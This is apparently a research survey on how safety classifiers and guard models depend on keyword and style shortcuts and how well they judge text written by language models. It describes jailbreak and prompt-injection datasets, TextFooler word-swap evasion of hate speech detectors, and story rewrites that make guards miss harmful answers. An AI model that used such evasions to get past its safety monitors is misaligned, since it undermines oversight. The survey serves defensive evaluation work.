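Tasawong and colleagues ran two tests to see whether guards use these words. First, they strung together up to 100 harm-associated words at random to make meaningless and therefore harmless prompts. WildGuard and NemoGuard, Nvidia's guard trained on Aegis 2.0, generally flagged these strings more often as they got longer, and more often than strings of random vocabulary. Second, they appended harmless-associated words to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. NemoGuard missed 135 of them, compared with about 40 implied by its normal recall on that benchmark. WildGuard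 missed 20, compared with about 5. The shortcut can therefore change decisions, but WildGuard still caught 97% of the harmful prompts with misleading words attached.

The study's benchmark results are harder to interpret. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, it was right 98% of the time on XSTest but 40% of the time on OR-Bench. Tasawong and colleagues attribute such differences to keywords, because XSTest's harmless prompts have a similar mix of keywords to WildGuard's harmless training prompts, while OR-Bench's don't. But OR-Bench's harmless prompts are also designed to sound harmful, so they would be difficult even for a classifier that didn't rely on keywords.

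XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard doesn't rely on keywords alone. In XSTest's harmful prompts, 36% of the words are harmless-associated and only 14% are harm-associated, which is similar to the proportions in WildGuard's harmless training examples. A classifier that only counted keywords would miss most of these prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

Keywords also help guards make correct decisions. Tasawong and colleagues tried to remove the influence of keywords on WildGuard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which kept the keywords but broke up the sentence, and subtracted a share of WildGuard's score for the shuffled prompt from its score for the original. At full strength, subtracting the effect of harm-associated words raised the share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Doing the same for harmless-associated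 words raised recall slightly, but a larger share of the flags were wrong.

The question words may partly indicate whether a person or a model wrote the prompt. People wrote a larger share of WildGuard's harmless prompts than of its harmful ones, and they may ask questions more often than the models that wrote the rest. Tasawong and colleagues didn't break the keywords down by prompt author, so their results don't show whether this is true.

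### Leaving one dataset out

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation splits the data by source instead of at random. With K datasets, the developer trains K classifiers, each on all the datasets except one, and tests each classifier on the dataset it didn't see, using a measure such as accuracy. Accuracy equals recall on a dataset of only harmful texts, and 1 minus the false positive rate on a dataset of only harmless texts. To get a single AUC, the developer pools the scores from all K classifiers. The developer then compares this AUC with the one from ordinary cross-validation.

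Fomin compared cross-validation with leaving each dataset out of training in turn, using 18 datasets that contain about 105,000 texts. Attacks make up 47% of the texts and include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails that an AI agent reads. The classifiers were logistic regressions on a language model's activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four models from three families, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

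Six of the datasets come with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on texts from the same source with one that wasn't.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
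| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulative and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

When Enron was left out of training, nearly all the emails left in the email-based datasets contained attacks. The probe then flagged 17.4% of Enron's harmless emails, compared with at most 2% of the harmless prompts in two general instruction datasets. It may have learned to associate the email format with attacks, although office emails also differ from instructions in content.

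On the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the probe hadn't been trained on the source, so single-label test sets don't explain the whole drop. The results also varied between language models in ways that would be hard to predict. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool results, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

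Some of the fall in AUC may come from scores being higher overall on some datasets than on others, even if the ranking within each dataset is good. The best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Tsatsos similarly found that a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. This is also a problem in practice, because an operator usually has to pick one threshold for all the texts a classifier will score.

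Probes can do much worse on unseen datasets when their training data is less varied. *False Sense of Security* trained each probe on Alpaca and a single harmful dataset. On two unseen datasets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes' recall ranged from 0% to 43%. For Llama-3.1-8B, recall on AdvBench was 15% or 42%, depending on the training set, whereas Fomin's probe on the same model reached 91% without having seen AdvBench. The probes differed in other ways, but the variety of Fomin's training data probably explains much of the gap.

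Recall was lowest when the harmful training examples came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset. Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly commands, so a probe could have learned to associate commands with harmlessness, the opposite of the association in WildGuard's data. This can't fully explain the low recall, because these probes flagged only 5% to 11% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, many of which are questions.

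### Finding the features that depend on one dataset

To see what the probes had learned, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time; chance would be 5.6%. When all the texts in a dataset have the same label, a probe could therefore easily use the activations to recognise the dataset and infer the label. But the 96.6% doesn't measure style alone, because datasets also differ in topic, and an attempt to steal a password is recognisable in any style.

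This classifier read the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. Fomin trained a probe on the same features, which gave each feature a weight, and then measured how much of the weight survived when the probe trained without each dataset in turn. The retention of feature j is

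rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is its weight with all datasets included and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight with dataset i left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 1.8 without Enron and to 0.2 without Mosscap. If no other omission reduces it further, its retention is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1. The feature owes nearly all its weight to Mosscap. A negative retention means that leaving out some dataset makes the feature count towards the opposite label.

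Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it rises from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless texts, so they would have looked like good evidence of an attack. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

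A feature can also have low retention because nearly all examples of the attack it detects come from one dataset. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection. Without Mosscap, even a feature that recognised such attacks perfectly would lose much of its weight, because the probe would have very few examples to learn it from. Six of the shortcut features on Llama depended on Mosscap, and some of them may represent that kind of attack rather than a quirk of the dataset. The formula also takes the minimum over all datasets, so one influential dataset is enough to make a feature count as a shortcut.

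Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Retention is useful for choosing features to inspect, but the share of features below the cut-off doesn't measure what share of the classifier's errors come from shortcuts.

The standard fixes did little either. Fomin tried seven.

| Fix | Change in accuracy on datasets left out |
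| --- | --- |
| Penalising activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Giving texts from large datasets less weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 points |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing harmful and harmless texts | about 0 |
| Removing the shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 points |

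Removing the directions that identify the dataset, which seems like the most direct remedy, lowered average accuracy. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry information about harm. This is expected when each dataset has its own kind of attack.

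### When an unseen dataset misleads

A classifier can do well on an unseen dataset because that dataset contains the same shortcut as its training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, found this in question answering. They ranked models trained on the dataset SQuAD by accuracy on five unseen datasets, and separately by how little they relied on known shortcuts, such as looking for an answer near words from the question. They then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.81 for the unseen dataset TriviaQA but 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, which made NaturalQuestions a much worse guide to shortcut reliance than SQuAD's own test questions, at 0.70. Models trained on several of the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, in two cases about five times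 as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD.

Safety datasets could share shortcuts in the same way. If the harmful examples in every dataset used crude slang, a classifier that relied on slang would still do well on any dataset the developer left out of training.

Leaving out a whole category of attack is a stricter test. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had evidently helped the probe classify the other. The two datasets may share a format, but they also share content, and a probe trained without any dataset of plain harmful requests has less chance to learn what such requests look like.

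A drop in performance on an unseen dataset is equally ambiguous. The new dataset may differ in format or author, but it may also cover different harms or follow a different labelling policy. None of the studies above held the other factors constant while changing whether a person or a model wrote the text. To isolate the effect of authorship, a test needs human and model texts with the same labelling policy and a similar mix of topics and formats. The studies' evidence also comes mostly from prompts, whereas a classifier that monitors a language model's output mainly reads responses.

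## Measuring the classifier on text written by language models

The most direct check is to run the safety classifier on labelled text from the language model it will monitor and compare its recall and false positive rate with those on human text. Most researchers who have done this studied hate speech, and most of their classifiers scored higher on model text than on human text. When classifiers scored low on model text, the cause was often something other than authorship.

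### How a style cue fails on model text

Suppose a classifier is trained only on texts written by people, and half of those texts are harmful. Informal style appears in 80% of the harmful texts and 20% of the harmless ones. A content signal, such as instructions for something dangerous, appears in 70% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones. Within each class, the two features are independent.

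The classifier adds the log-odds from each feature. Informal style contributes log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and formal style contributes −1.39. The content signal contributes log(0.7 / 0.1) = 1.95, and its absence contributes log(0.3 / 0.9) = −1.10. The classifier turns the sum s into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). An informal text with the content signal has s = 3.33 and a score of 0.97.

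Suppose the classifier monitors a language model that writes informally only 5% of the time, whether or not the text is harmful. The content signal appears as often as before.

| Style | Content signal | Score | Share of people's harmful texts | Share of the model's harmful texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal | Yes | 0.97 | 56% | 3.5% |
| Formal | Yes | 0.64 | 14% | 66.5% |
| Informal | No | 0.57 | 24% | 1.5% |
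| Formal | No | 0.08 | 6% | 28.5% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the texts in the first three rows. Its recall is 56 + 14 + 24 = 94% on people's texts and 3.5 + 66.5 + 1.5 = 71.5% on the model's. At a threshold of 0.7, it flags only those in the first row, so its recall is 56% on people's texts and 3.5% on the model's. The false positive rate is also lower on the model's texts, at 14.5% compared with 28% at the lower threshold and 0.5% compared with 2% at the higher one.

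At a threshold of 0.6, however, recall is 70% for both authors, because the classifier then flags exactly the texts with the content signal. A recall test at that threshold would therefore show no difference between them. The AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on the model's texts, which is what the content signal would achieve alone. So the classifier still ranks these texts as well as its content signal allows, and the near-total failure at 0.7 is mostly due to a badly placed threshold. A developer would have to measure both recall and AUC to see the failure and how much of it comes from the threshold.

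### HateBench

The best-known measurement of this kind is in *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which asked six language models to write about each of 34 identity groups, such as Buddhists or immigrants. Of the six prompts used for each group, three asked for something toxic, harmful or negative, and three were positive or neutral. The researchers sent each prompt three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreak prompts, which gave 11,016 responses.

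Three of the researchers labelled the responses, using the United Nations' definition of hate speech as attacks or pejorative language aimed at people because of who they are. They discarded 3,178 refusals, which left 7,838 texts, 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless. They then ran eight hate speech detectors on these texts and on 39,565 human comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

The table gives each detector's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

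| Author of the texts | TweetHate | Perspective | LFTW | OpenAI Moderation | Detoxify (original) | BERT-HateXplain | HSBERT | Detoxify (unbiased) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.742 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.543 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.840 | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.905 | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.813 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4 | 0.824 | 0.621 | 0.710 | 0.658 | 0.598 | 0.613 | 0.606 | 0.584 |
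| Vicuna | 0.949 | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.909 | 0.835 | 0.828 | 0.880 | 0.784 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.917 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.759 |
| Dolly2 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.852 | 0.747 | 0.676 | 0.788 | 0.715 |
| OPT | 0.731 | 0.715 | 0.687 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.653 | 0.606 | 0.706 |

In 46 of the 48 combinations of detector and language model, all except Perspective on GPT-4 and TweetHate on OPT, the detector scored higher on the model's text than on text written by people. If training on human posts generally made detectors fail on model text, they should have scored lower on model text in most combinations.

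But the human comments are a poor control. Crowd workers on another project labelled them, while Shen and colleagues labelled the model texts, so the two sets may follow different standards. The model texts may also be easier to classify. Half of the prompts asked for abuse and most of the others for praise, whereas a real comment may be a joke or a reply to something outside the detector's input. The table therefore shows only that any drop in performance caused by machine authorship was too small to outweigh these differences, not that detectors are better at judging model text.

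### Why scores fell on GPT-4

Perspective's score dropped from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.621 on GPT-4's. The drop seems to come from harmless texts, as Perspective's false positive rate rose from 18.5% to 53.7%. This suggests that Perspective, at least, is an exception to Shen and colleagues' conclusion that detectors can't identify hate speech from more capable models.

Its recall on GPT-4 isn't reported, but it follows from the other numbers. Perspective cleared 336 of GPT-4's 726 harmless texts and wrongly flagged 390. Suppose it caught 315 of the 321 hateful texts, which is 98%, and missed 6. Then

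F1 for hateful texts = 2 × 315 / (2 × 315 + 390 + 6) = 0.61

F1 for harmless texts = 2 × 336 / (2 × 336 + 390 + 6) = 0.63

The average matches the reported 0.62, and a noticeably lower recall would lower it. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives a recall of about 94%. So Perspective caught at least as large a share of GPT-4's hate speech as of GPT-3.5's, and nearly all of the drop in its score came from false alarms.

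Swearing probably caused many of the false positives. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's, close to Perspective's false positive rates of 54% and 18%. These similar rates don't prove that Perspective flagged the texts that contained profanity. But in one published example, OpenAI's Moderation flagged as hate a profanity-filled compliment about how good women are at multitasking. Removing the swearwords would not change the correct label, so swearing is a shortcut here.

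However, GPT-4 swore because both jailbreak prompts told the models to use lots of profanity, with at least two swearwords in every sentence. It apparently followed this instruction even when its responses were nice. The result is therefore good evidence that detectors react to crude language, but weak evidence about how they would treat GPT-4's ordinary prose. A classifier trained on people's crude abuse should make the opposite error on polite model text and miss harm.

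Shen and colleagues also blame GPT-4's richer vocabulary. Its texts had a type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) of 0.123, compared with 0.100 for GPT-3.5. But this ratio falls as a sample grows. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) describes vocabulary growth with Heaps' law, V(n) = K · nᵝ, where V(n) is the number of distinct words in a sample of n words and β is usually below 1. The type-token ratio is then K · nᵝ⁻¹. GPT-4's labelled texts contain roughly 50,000 words and GPT-3.5's roughly 86,000. If β is 0.6, a plausible value, the smaller sample would have a ratio 24% higher even if the same writer had produced both, which is close to the observed difference of 23%. So if Shen and colleagues computed the ratio on all the texts, sample size could explain the whole difference.

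GPT-4's texts were also harder to read and less predictable by other measures, so its vocabulary may still have been unusual. But these differences had little effect on TweetHate, a detector trained on tweets, whose score fell only from 0.840 to 0.824 on the same texts.

The third explanation is that GPT-4's texts are unlike human ones. Shen and colleagues mapped the texts with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other, and GPT-4's texts were the furthest from the human ones. However, large distances on such maps are unreliable. The explanation also fits poorly with the other results. If distance from human text were the main problem, detectors should do best on human text, but they generally did worst on it.

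OPT's low scores may instead come from disagreement over the labels, since even an excellent detector will get a mediocre score when people can't agree on the label. The three labellers agreed much less about OPT's texts than about GPT-4's, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.610 compared with 0.961, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

HateBench also tested deliberate evasion. An attack called TextFooler, which swaps important words for near-synonyms until the detector changes its classification, succeeded at least 96% of the time against Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate. It needed between 207 and 329 queries per text on average. The detectors are therefore fragile under deliberate attack, but a language model will produce such texts only by accident when evasion isn't the goal.

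### Tests on newer models

All six of HateBench's language models are now obsolete. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (September 2026), Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the study and added GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The detectors again did considerably worse on the human-written comments than on most of the models' texts.

The replication doesn't show whether detectors would catch hate speech from a leading model. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts, with or without the jailbreak prompts, and neither did the current version of GPT-4, so the detectors' recall on these models' texts could not be measured. Of the three added models, only Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote hate speech, and it is a small model that was already old in 2026.

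The labels are also a problem. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the new texts, and it agreed with people on 87.6% of a sample of 900. On the new texts, OpenAI's newer moderation model had the highest F1 score, 0.891, compared with 0.824 for TweetHate. On the original texts, which people had labelled, TweetHate scored slightly higher, at 0.844 to 0.838. The new texts differ in other ways, but Becker and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's detector benefited because another OpenAI model supplied the labels. Concepts like hate speech are judged partly by intuition, so such a bias could easily arise.

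They also show that the results depend heavily on the threshold. When they chose a new threshold for each detector to maximise its F1, nearly all the detectors flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including "Gay people are awesome". This problem did not appear with the original study's thresholds.

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of synthetic test questions, tested three guard models on questions about self-harm. One guard classified 13.7% of the human-written questions as safe, compared with 56.4% of the questions that the study's system had generated with a language model. If all the questions should have been flagged, the guard's recall was 86% on the human-written questions and 44% on the generated ones.

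However, the generated questions probably didn't all deserve to be flagged. The human-written questions came from a dataset on suicidal ideation in social media forums. The generated ones covered many situations and kinds of user, including researchers and healthcare professionals, and a researcher's question about the severity of injuries may well be safe. Reviewers checked that the questions were about self-harm, but that doesn't establish that a guard should flag them. Rashid and colleagues also had a language model write questions without their system's detailed taxonomy, and the guards let fewer of those through. Models wrote both sets, so machine authorship can't explain the difference. The researchers guess that guards miss nuanced questions, which fits the evidence better.

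### When the same model writes true and false text

The cleanest way to remove the authorship cue is to have one model write both classes of text. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) did this for misinformation. Its detector, built on the news language model Grover, was among the best at the time at recognising machine-written articles.

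The researchers took CNN articles with questions about them and had Grover write an answer to each question. People marked the answers as true or false, and each answer was appended to its article. After training on examples, the detector told false answers from true ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing the larger class. Part of this modest success came from length, since false answers tended to be longer and a classifier given only the length got 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy was 62%.

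When the true answers came from people instead, the detector's accuracy rose to 83%. The detector could now succeed by recognizing text written by Grover, though falsehoods were no easier to spot. A developer who tests a safety classifier on harmful text from models and harmless text from people will get a similarly inflated score.

The detector was even better at finding machine text in general. When trained on the same kind of text it was tested on, it reached 94% accuracy on whole articles and 95% on articles where a model had written only the last 1%. Without that training, accuracy was 90% on whole articles and only 37% on articles with a machine-written ending. Detectors have improved since, but *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that even a strong modern one performs worse on unfamiliar data and rates many human texts as almost certainly machine-written.

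In a second experiment, Schuster and colleagues made New York Times articles false by inserting or deleting "not" or "no". The detector's accuracy was 53% with two changes and 65% with six or ten. People wrote almost every word of both the true and the false articles, although this experiment is often cited alongside the first as evidence about machine-written misinformation. It shows that the detector couldn't reliably distinguish true articles from false ones, regardless of who wrote them.

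Misinformation is also a hard test because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. One volunteer given the same task as the detector did slightly worse, with an F1 of 0.68, and another who could look things up reached 0.84. By contrast, the harm in instructions for making a weapon is visible in the text. A safety classifier that judges content could do very well on them even when one model writes both classes, so 71% is not a good estimate of how it would perform. The experiment matters because it shows how far a score can fall when authorship no longer distinguishes the classes.

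### Other reasons for missing harm in model text

A classifier can have low recall on text written by language models because the harm is implicit, the test defines harm differently, or the topic or format is new. Two older studies show how large these effects can be.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, ran five classifiers on toxic text from several sources. The table below shows the share of toxic texts that each classifier missed. The first four columns of figures are for Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation and two classifiers the researchers trained, one on ToxiGen and one on BAD, a set of conversations in which crowd workers provoked chatbots. The last column is for an LLM judge.

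| Toxic texts | Author | Perspective | Moderation | ToxiGen | BAD | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets with offensive words | People | 14% | 73% | 14% | 2% | 6% |
| Implicit hate from Twitter | People | 73% | 75% | 42% | 16% | 11% |
| Implicit hate from ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 72% | 68% | 34% | 21% | 9% |
| Replies written to be implicitly toxic | GPT-3.5 | 97% | 97% | 75% | 64% | 58% |

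Perspective missed 14% of human-written explicit abuse and 73% of human-written implicit hate, a difference of 59 points. Its miss rate was almost the same for GPT-3's implicit hate as for people's, and the other four classifiers' miss rates differed by at most 9 points in either direction. If the classifiers had relied heavily on human style, they should have missed far more of GPT-3's texts.

The classifiers look worse in the last row, where Wen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be toxic without toxic words and suggested euphemism, sarcasm and metaphor. Nobody asked people to write replies under the same instructions, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from GPT-3.5's style and how much from the subtlety it was asked for. Given the rows above, I expect subtlety to explain most of it.

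A small test in HateBench had a similar result. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for harmful remarks that hate speech detectors would miss. Perspective caught 64% of the hateful ones, compared with 87% in the main collection, while Moderation and TweetHate still caught over 90%. The test had only about 20 such hateful texts. Becker and colleagues also cite SoftHateBench, a 2026 benchmark on which many systems that catch explicit hate miss hostile arguments written in measured language.

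People typed all of ToxicChat's prompts into a chatbot, so model style can't explain classifiers' errors on them. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool had a recall of 11.7% on these prompts and Perspective 2.7%, both worse than almost any result on model text. They point out that earlier toxicity benchmarks came mostly from social media, where people state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A RoBERTa model they trained on six older toxicity datasets combined had an F1 of 0.427 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.721 when they trained it on ToxicChat's own examples. If either tool had a recall of 10% on chatbot responses, that alone wouldn't show that machine authorship was the cause, because recall can be this low on text that people wrote.

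Miss rates also depend on how harm is defined. In Wen and colleagues' table, Moderation missed 73% of the offensive tweets, although these were the easiest texts for the other classifiers. The tweets came from a search for offensive words, and a tweet can be full of those without breaking OpenAI's policy. In *NodeSyn*, an LLM judge rated 16% of chatbot replies to the generated self-harm questions as unsafe, while no guard flagged more than 4.2%. Under the judge's instructions, some replies counted as risky because they failed to offer help resources. A guard trained to look for encouragement of self-harm could correctly pass such a reply under its own policy.

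Language models also tend to write longer text than people do. Schaffelder and Gatt had twelve language models answer questions that people had already answered, and the models' answers were about three times as long on average. A classifier trained on short comments may handle long answers badly whether a person or a model wrote them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that long texts and conversations with many turns are hard for probes in particular.

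These differences can produce a large drop without any effect of authorship. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of explicit harm and 50% of implicit harm, and does so equally well for people and models. If 80% of people's harmful texts are explicit, its recall on them is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. If only 30% of a model's are, its recall is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 50 = 63.5%. The fair comparison is within each kind of harm, or with the kinds reweighted to the same mix:

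adjusted recall = Σ wₖ · rₖ

where rₖ is the recall on kind k for one author, and wₖ is a fixed share used for both authors. With shares of 80% and 20%, the adjusted recall is 86% for both, and the apparent effect of authorship is gone.

### Repeating the measurement when the model changes

A result for one language model may not hold for its successor, as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shows. A developer can rerun the test with each new model.

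1. **Fix the classifier.** Record its version and its threshold, and keep both the same for every model in the comparison. This isn't always possible with a commercial service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, criticise Google for updating Perspective without version numbers or disclosure. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026, after which nobody can repeat the measurements that used it.

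2. **Collect harmful and harmless text from each model.** Use the same set of prompts for the old model and the new one, with harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. If possible, have people write responses to a sample of the prompts too. Otherwise, find existing human texts that match in topic, length and format.

3. **Record how each text was obtained.** If the new model refuses everything, only the false positive rate can be measured on its own output. Jailbreak prompts may get around the refusals, but they shouldn't dictate the tone, or the test will measure the classifier's reaction to the jailbreak. A version of the model without safety training is another source of harmful text, although its style may be closer to people's than that of the released model.

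4. **Label everything together.** The same people should label the human and model texts in a random order, following the classifier's own policy, without being told who wrote what. They should also mark whether any harm is explicit or implicit.

5. **Compare recall, false positive rate and AUC.** Do this overall and within each topic, range of lengths and kind of harm.

Detecting a small drop in recall takes more than 200 harmful texts per model. With 200 texts and a recall of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 points. For the difference in recall between two models with 200 texts each, the interval is about ±6 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be noise.

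Labelling takes the most work, and software may help decide which texts to label first. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a guard's verdict on a text is right. On 13 unseen datasets, the best kind of predictor was 10 to 26 points more accurate, on average, than assuming the guard was always right. The gain was smaller for better guards. Texts that such a predictor picks out are useful for finding errors, but recall has to be measured on a random sample, because a sample chosen for its likely errors will make any classifier look worse than it is.

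If recall falls but AUC doesn't, the developer should try a new threshold before retraining. If recall falls only on implicit harm, and the classifier misses implicit harm written by people just as often, the new model's style probably isn't the cause. Style is a much more likely cause if the drop persists within every topic, length and kind of harm. A second classifier can also help to interpret a change. When Llama Guard's flags rose in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, the success rate of attacks from a separate benchmark, HarmBench, fell or stayed near zero, which made it more likely that the extra flags were false alarms.

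A drop that remains after all these comparisons could still come from a difference in content that nobody recorded. To show that style causes the drop, the developer has to change a text's style while keeping its content the same.

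## Rewriting texts to change style but not meaning

A counterfactual paraphrase changes a text's style but keeps its meaning and correct label. If a safety classifier flags only one of the two versions, it has misclassified one of them, and style is the first cause to consider. Few researchers have tested safety classifiers this way. In the most careful attempt, turning harmful answers into stories made some classifiers miss more of them. In a cruder test, a classifier still flagged almost all of a set of 4chan posts after language models rewrote them. Rewriting affects fake news detectors much more, but their task is harder.

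### The procedure

The test compares flip rates. A flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes after a rewrite.

1. Choose harmful and harmless texts, some by people and some by the language model that the classifier will monitor. Don't choose them by the classifier's verdict, because texts that it already flags can only flip to harmless.
2. Have a language model rewrite the human texts in the monitored model's style, and the monitored model's texts in the way people write.
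3. Have the same rewriter produce a control version of each text, with new wording but the original style.
4. Have people label all the versions in a random order, without seeing the classifier's scores. They should also compare each rewrite with its original and reject it if the meaning has changed.
5. Run the classifier on every version at one fixed threshold. Count the flips to harmless and the flips to harmful separately.
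6. Compare the flips after the style rewrite with those after the control rewrite.

Rewriting people's texts to read like a model's, and a model's to read like people's, helps to show whether a drop in recall comes from the classifier relying on style or from the rewriter softening the harm. If the classifier has learned to associate people's slang with harm, it should miss more of people's harmful texts once they read like model prose, and catch more of the model's harmful texts once they contain slang. A rewriter that softens everything would lower recall in both cases.

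### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests 400 harmful texts by people and gets these results.

| | Style rewrite | Control rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips to harmless | 60 | 20 |
| Flips to harmful | 12 | 14 |
| No change | 328 | 366 |
| Flip rate | 18% | 8.5% |

If a rewrite had no systematic effect, about as many labels would flip one way as the other. McNemar's test checks this using only the texts that flipped. With b flips to harmless and c flips to harmful, the statistic is

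(b − c)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The style rewrite gives (60 − 12)² / 72 = 32, far above what chance would be likely to produce. The control gives (20 − 14)² / 34 = 1.1, which chance could easily produce.

The net effect on recall is (60 − 12) / 400 = 12 points for the style rewrite and (20 − 14) / 400 = 1.5 points for the control. The difference attributed to the change of style is 10.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.9 points if the two rewrites flip labels independently. The developer can also test this difference by applying McNemar's formula to the style and control versions of each text, leaving out the original.

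Flips depend on the threshold, so it also helps to compare the average scores of the two versions.

### Ordinary rewording changes labels too

The control matters because guard models can be sensitive to any change in wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, respond to prompts from ToxiGen and then rephrase its responses while keeping the meaning and tone. At least one paraphrase flipped the label for between 36% and 75% of the texts that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, but for at most 0.8% of those it had confidently rated safe.

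These figures count a text if any of its paraphrases flips the label, so they are higher than the flip rate for a single paraphrase. If each paraphrase independently flips the label with probability p, the chance that at least one of n paraphrases does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 40% when p = 5% and n = 10. Some of the percentages also seem to be based on very few texts (35.71% is 5 out of 14), so the guards may have confidently rated few texts unsafe.

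Pinneri and Louizos also had texts rewritten as Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. Depending on the guard, 20% to 85% of the texts confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewrite that flipped the label. For the guard with the 85% rate, ordinary paraphrases had already flipped 75%. Compared with ordinary paraphrases, the new styles raised the rate by at most 10 points for four guards and lowered it for both versions of Granite Guardian.

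For texts confidently rated safe, however, the rate rose from under 1% to between 6% and 49%. Unusual styles seem to have caused many false alarms but few extra misses, if the two sets of texts and paraphrases were comparable. But none of these styles resembles a language model's normal prose.

### Turning harmful answers into stories

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) contains the published test closest to the full procedure. It used another model, Mistral Nemo, to rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless language-model answers, each as a bullet-point list, a formal news item and a story. New human labels, made without access to the original labels, matched them for 99% to 100% of the texts in each style. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each classifier missed.

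| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

There was no control rewrite, but the bullet-point versions come close to one, because the same rewriter produced them and chatbots often answer in lists anyway. These versions hardly changed the results, so rewriting alone probably didn't cause the misses on the story versions.

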